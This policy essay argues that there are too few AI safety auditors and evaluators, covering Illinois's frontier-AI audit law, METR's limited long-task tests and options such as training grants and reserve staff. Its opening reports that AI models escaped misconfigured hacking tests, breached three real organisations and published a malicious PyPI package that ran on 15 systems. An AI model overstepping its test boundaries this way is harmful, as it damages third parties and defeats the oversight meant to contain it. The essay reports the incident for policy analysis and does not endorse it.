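In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and the incidents went back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

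A test of an AI model's hacking ability needs realistic targets inside a network with no route to the outside world. If someone leaves a route open, the model may attack a real business, either because it can't tell the business from a practice target or because it can but attacks anyway. Running the test safely takes people who can seal the network, watch the model and stop it. An evaluation team could first run a harmless program that tries every way out of the network, much as Fort Detrick's safety staff used a stand-in bacterium to look for leaks.

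Anthropic is rich and employs many specialists, so the incidents don't prove that it was short of people. Its staff may have made a mistake. But the breaches began in April and became public at the end of July, which suggests that nobody was watching closely enough to catch them at once. A small auditor or government office would probably find the same tests harder to contain.

The second example is a shortage of tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in 50% of attempts. By May 2026, METR could say only that this figure was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long (The Decoder, 2026, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*).

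Five tasks are too few to tell a mediocre performance from an excellent one. If a model completes 3 of 5 independent tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. Cutting the standard error to 5 percentage points takes about 100 tasks, because

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05.

Suppose METR wrote 100 tasks of 16 hours and paid three people to do each one. Just timing people on the tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly three years of work for one person. If each task took a month, or 160 hours, the timing would take 28 years. Evaluators could save a lot of this work by estimating the times instead of measuring them, but the results would be less accurate. Either way, each new test requires more skilled labour as the models get better, and the people who can write a realistic month-long programming task are the ones that AI companies most want to hire.

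### Audits with a date

Most needs for AI safety expertise are still forecasts, but the law now sets dates for a few. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside safety audits of the largest AI developers. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

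Each year the company must hire an auditor with "demonstrated competence in frontier model safety". Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements for its safety framework, a published document on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor's report must also cover the company's internal controls and the auditor's own methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

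After Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns about the bill, legislators moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who could act as an auditor, according to Capitol News Illinois. The extra year may help the supply of auditors more than anything else they did.

California now has a registry of AI auditors, according to *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* (Gizmodo, 2026). A registry helps customers find auditors and can help a state notice bad ones, but it doesn't train new ones. California has also increased the demand for auditors with a new law that requires companies offering companion chatbots to commission independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. These audits need some different skills, but the same firms may well compete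 for both kinds of work.

Since October, the date by which AI auditors will be needed has moved earlier. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included outside audits but set no timetable. On 3 December the White House announced a timetable. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Nobody can train an auditor in four weeks, so the companies will have to choose people who already do similar work. The accord is not binding, and a company could satisfy its wording by hiring an accounting firm that has never tested a model.

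The Illinois audit requirement looks fairly secure. At the end of November the Act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits start, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and one Democrat, Lori Trahan, is reworking a federal AI bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits for AI systems that help to build new models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own audits only if those rules also include independent audits.

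### A staffing example

Illinois supplies two of the terms in the timing condition for specialist capacity, the recognition date and the date of need. Everything else here is an assumption:

- Eight companies are large enough for the duty to apply (assumption).
- Each audit takes ten specialists four months (assumption).
- A specialist can spend ten months of the year on audits (assumption).
- No auditors are available at the start (assumption, and too pessimistic).
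- Audit firms wait six months after the signing before they decide to hire (assumption).
- Recruitment and training take twelve months (assumption).

Auditing eight companies, with ten specialists spending four months a year on each, takes 320 person-months a year. If the audits are spread evenly over the year, 32 specialists can do the work. If all eight companies want their audits at the same time, the audit firms need 80 specialists, about one in eight of the technical safety researchers counted in 2025.

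The signing on 6 July 2026, plus six months, plus twelve months, gives 6 January 2028. The auditors would be ready five days late. That is close enough not to matter, especially since a company might start its first audit later in 2028, but it leaves no room for anything to go wrong. The result depends mostly on the training time:

| Recruitment and training (assumed) | Latest decision for 1 January 2028 | Position in early December 2026 |
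|---|---|---|
| 6 months, for evaluators who learn auditing | 1 July 2027 | Nearly seven months left |
| 12 months | 1 January 2027 | Less than a month left |
| 24 months, as for American nuclear inspectors | 1 January 2026 | Missed before the Act was signed |

Some demand for auditors will also come before the legal date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit first. Trial audits would give auditors useful practice, but firms would need some auditors in 2027.

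The size of the team is even less certain than the training time. An audit that only compares a company's conduct with its published framework might take four people two months. For the whole state, that makes 64 person-months, or about seven specialists if the work is spread evenly. An audit that repeats the company's tests for dangerous capabilities might need more than ten people. The Act specifies what kind of expert the auditors must be, but the state could need 7 or 80 of them, depending on how much checking people come to expect from an audit.

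A shortage of good auditors may not be obvious. When the NRC lacks reviewers, a company has to wait for its permit, but the penalties Morrison Foerster lists for Illinois are fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that cannot find a good auditor therefore has a reason to hire a poor one to meet the deadline. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually hope to be rehired the next year.

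The state will need experts too. From 2027 its Emergency Management Agency must receive reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Eight companies reporting every three months would send 32 summaries a year, and the agency will need someone who can tell when one is misleading. It has some experience of technical hazards, since it absorbed the state's Department of Nuclear Safety in 2003. It can also charge developers for its administrative costs, so it depends less on the legislature for money.

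### The timing of labour

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether a year of work on threats to humanity's survival does more good early or late, and identified five considerations. He expected people to work on these threats for decades.

Nearsightedness favours waiting, because people see a problem more clearly as it gets closer and waste less effort on the wrong version of it. The other four mostly favour starting early. Course setting, or changing the direction of a field, is easier before many people have committed to one. Self-improvement brings benefits in all the years that follow. Growth matters because one person can recruit and train several others. Serial depth means some work has to happen in sequence, as when one experiment depends on the result of another, so adding people at the end cannot make up for lost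 years.

Ord concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and leave more of the detailed research on particular dangers until later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialist can spend a year either testing models or teaching four newcomers, two of whom stay in the field for five years. Teaching then produces ten years of work, compared with one year from testing. But if the newcomers need another year of practice before they are useful, and a dangerous system arrives within two years, teaching produces no useful work in time. Ord's decade ended in 2024, and the argument for growth gets weaker as the deadline approaches.

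### Waiting to see what the systems need

The case for waiting rests largely on Ord's point about nearsightedness, but gives it more weight than he does. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A more moderate version is that specialists can't learn to make a system safe until they know how it works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 research agenda relied heavily on logic and decision theory. Someone who had trained for it would have needed to learn much more to evaluate a language model, a huge network of numbers that nobody designed line by line.

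Other early work lasted better. Two of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are still central ten years later: systems that exploit a flawed score, and the difficulty of supervising work too long or complex to check. The people who did this work were also useful after the technology changed. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, later became the US institute's head of AI safety. An early programme that taught people machine learning and experimental method would have served governments well in 2023, even if it had got the details wrong.

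The speed of the UK's hiring is some evidence that a government can wait until it needs experts before recruiting them. But the UK's institute could recruit 50 years' worth of experience in under three months because companies and universities had already trained the people, and few other governments were trying to hire them. A dozen new audit firms and agencies recruiting at the same time in 2027 would find it much harder.

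### Three ways AI may differ

METR reported in 2025 that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time nearer four months. At the faster rate, that length would double six times during the two years it takes to train a nuclear inspector. Reactors take years to build, so their regulators get some notice, but an AI developer can release a model with a new ability a few months after anyone first suspects it is possible. It is therefore risky to wait for a clear need before training people from scratch. Narrow training is also risky, because a course built around this year's tests may be out of date by the time the students finish.

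Some needs come with more warning. Illinois gave eighteen months' notice of its audits, and the EU gave two years' notice of its enforcement powers.

The people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that make them. Governments therefore have to recruit from the industry they are checking and compete with its pay. The AEC and the NRC also had to recruit from industry and compete with its pay, but a university could own a small research reactor, whereas no university can train a model as large as those of the leading companies.

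Concentration also makes independence harder. Many people who leave an AI company own shares in it, and the Illinois ban on financial interests could exclude them from auditing it, depending on how the state applies the ban to individual staff. A stock market listing would help, because former employees could then sell their shares. Anthropic registered for one in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

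**AI doing the safety work.** AI systems may be able to do part of the work of AI safety. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) argues that they can do one part of it, correcting models that behave in ways their developers did not want. If this is right, a government that trains thousands of people for this research could repeat past over-forecasts, with students graduating as the work disappears.

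Some jobs look much easier to automate than others. An AI system can read a million lines of test records faster than any person, and could probably help METR write longer tasks. But someone has to notice a failure before it can be corrected, and the worst failures may be the ones that no test detects. It is also unclear who should check the automated researchers, particularly if they are built on the same model they are meant to correct. An audit by a developer's own system would not be meaningfully independent. Automation is therefore a good reason to train fewer people for routine testing, but audit firms and regulators will still need experienced staff who can disagree with an AI system.

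### Four ways to prepare

Governments can combine four measures that cost less than hiring hundreds of people now and that suit different parts of the problem.

| Measure | How soon it helps | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grants | One to several years | A larger pool of people | Graduates may find no funded posts |
| Secondments | Weeks or months | Knowledge of the newest models | Conflicts of interest |
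| Reserve staff | Days | Incidents and sudden peaks of work | Skills go out of date |
| Funding released by a preset trigger | As soon as recruits are ready | Avoiding delays in deciding | A badly chosen trigger |

Training grants have the widest effect but take the longest to work. By February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had raised £27 million for the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. At an assumed £150,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 180 researcher-years. But the project funds research, and an auditor also needs practice in questioning a company's managers and judging how far to trust their evidence. A grant that paid for a year inside an audit team would help more with the Illinois problem. It should lead to a funded post, or its graduates may be left without work, like the American cybersecurity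 scholars whose promised government jobs did not exist.

Secondments are the quickest way for governments to get knowledge that only the companies have. A company engineer could spend a year at a government institute, or a government evaluator could spend six months inside a company. The engineer may go easy on an employer she expects to return to. The UK and EU could reduce this risk by barring her from cases that involve that employer, as Japan's nuclear regulator does. American agencies can also borrow staff from universities and non-profits under existing law, which avoids most of the conflict of interest but brings in fewer people who have worked on the largest models.

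A reserve of specialists would suit incidents, which come without notice. An AI version of the Computer Emergency Response Team could keep five permanent staff at $230,000 a year each and pay 100 reservists $1,500 a day for ten days of exercises a year. This would cost about $2.65 million a year, compared with $23 million for 100 full-time specialists. The reservists would need regular access to current models to avoid practising on outdated ones. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members formed in November 2026, plans to act as a rapid-response body by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and government, according to Lau and colleagues. Those contacts would be helpful, but they have their own jobs and nobody has trained them to work together.

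Under a preset trigger, the legislature agrees in advance to give an agency a set amount of money when a measurable event occurs. This is the only one of the four options that deals directly with delay in deciding, which took up most of the long intervals in the historical cases. Illinois has a similar trigger for companies. A developer that grows past the revenue limit after 2027 has 90 days before the audit duty applies, which is enough time to hire an auditor but far too little to train one.

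The trigger has to go off early enough to allow for training. If training takes twelve months and the measured ability doubles every four months, the ability will double three times before the recruits are ready, so the trigger must be set at one-eighth of the level at which the agency will need them. An agency that needed more evaluators by the time models could complete month-long tasks of 160 hours would have to set it at 20 hours. That is already beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, so the money might come too late or in response to a wrong measurement. Companies would also have some reason to dispute any measurement that triggered funding for more scrutiny of them.

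Passing a law is a simpler trigger for funding training. When a legislature creates an audit duty, it could release money for training on the day the governor signs the bill, and base the duty's start date on how long the training will take.
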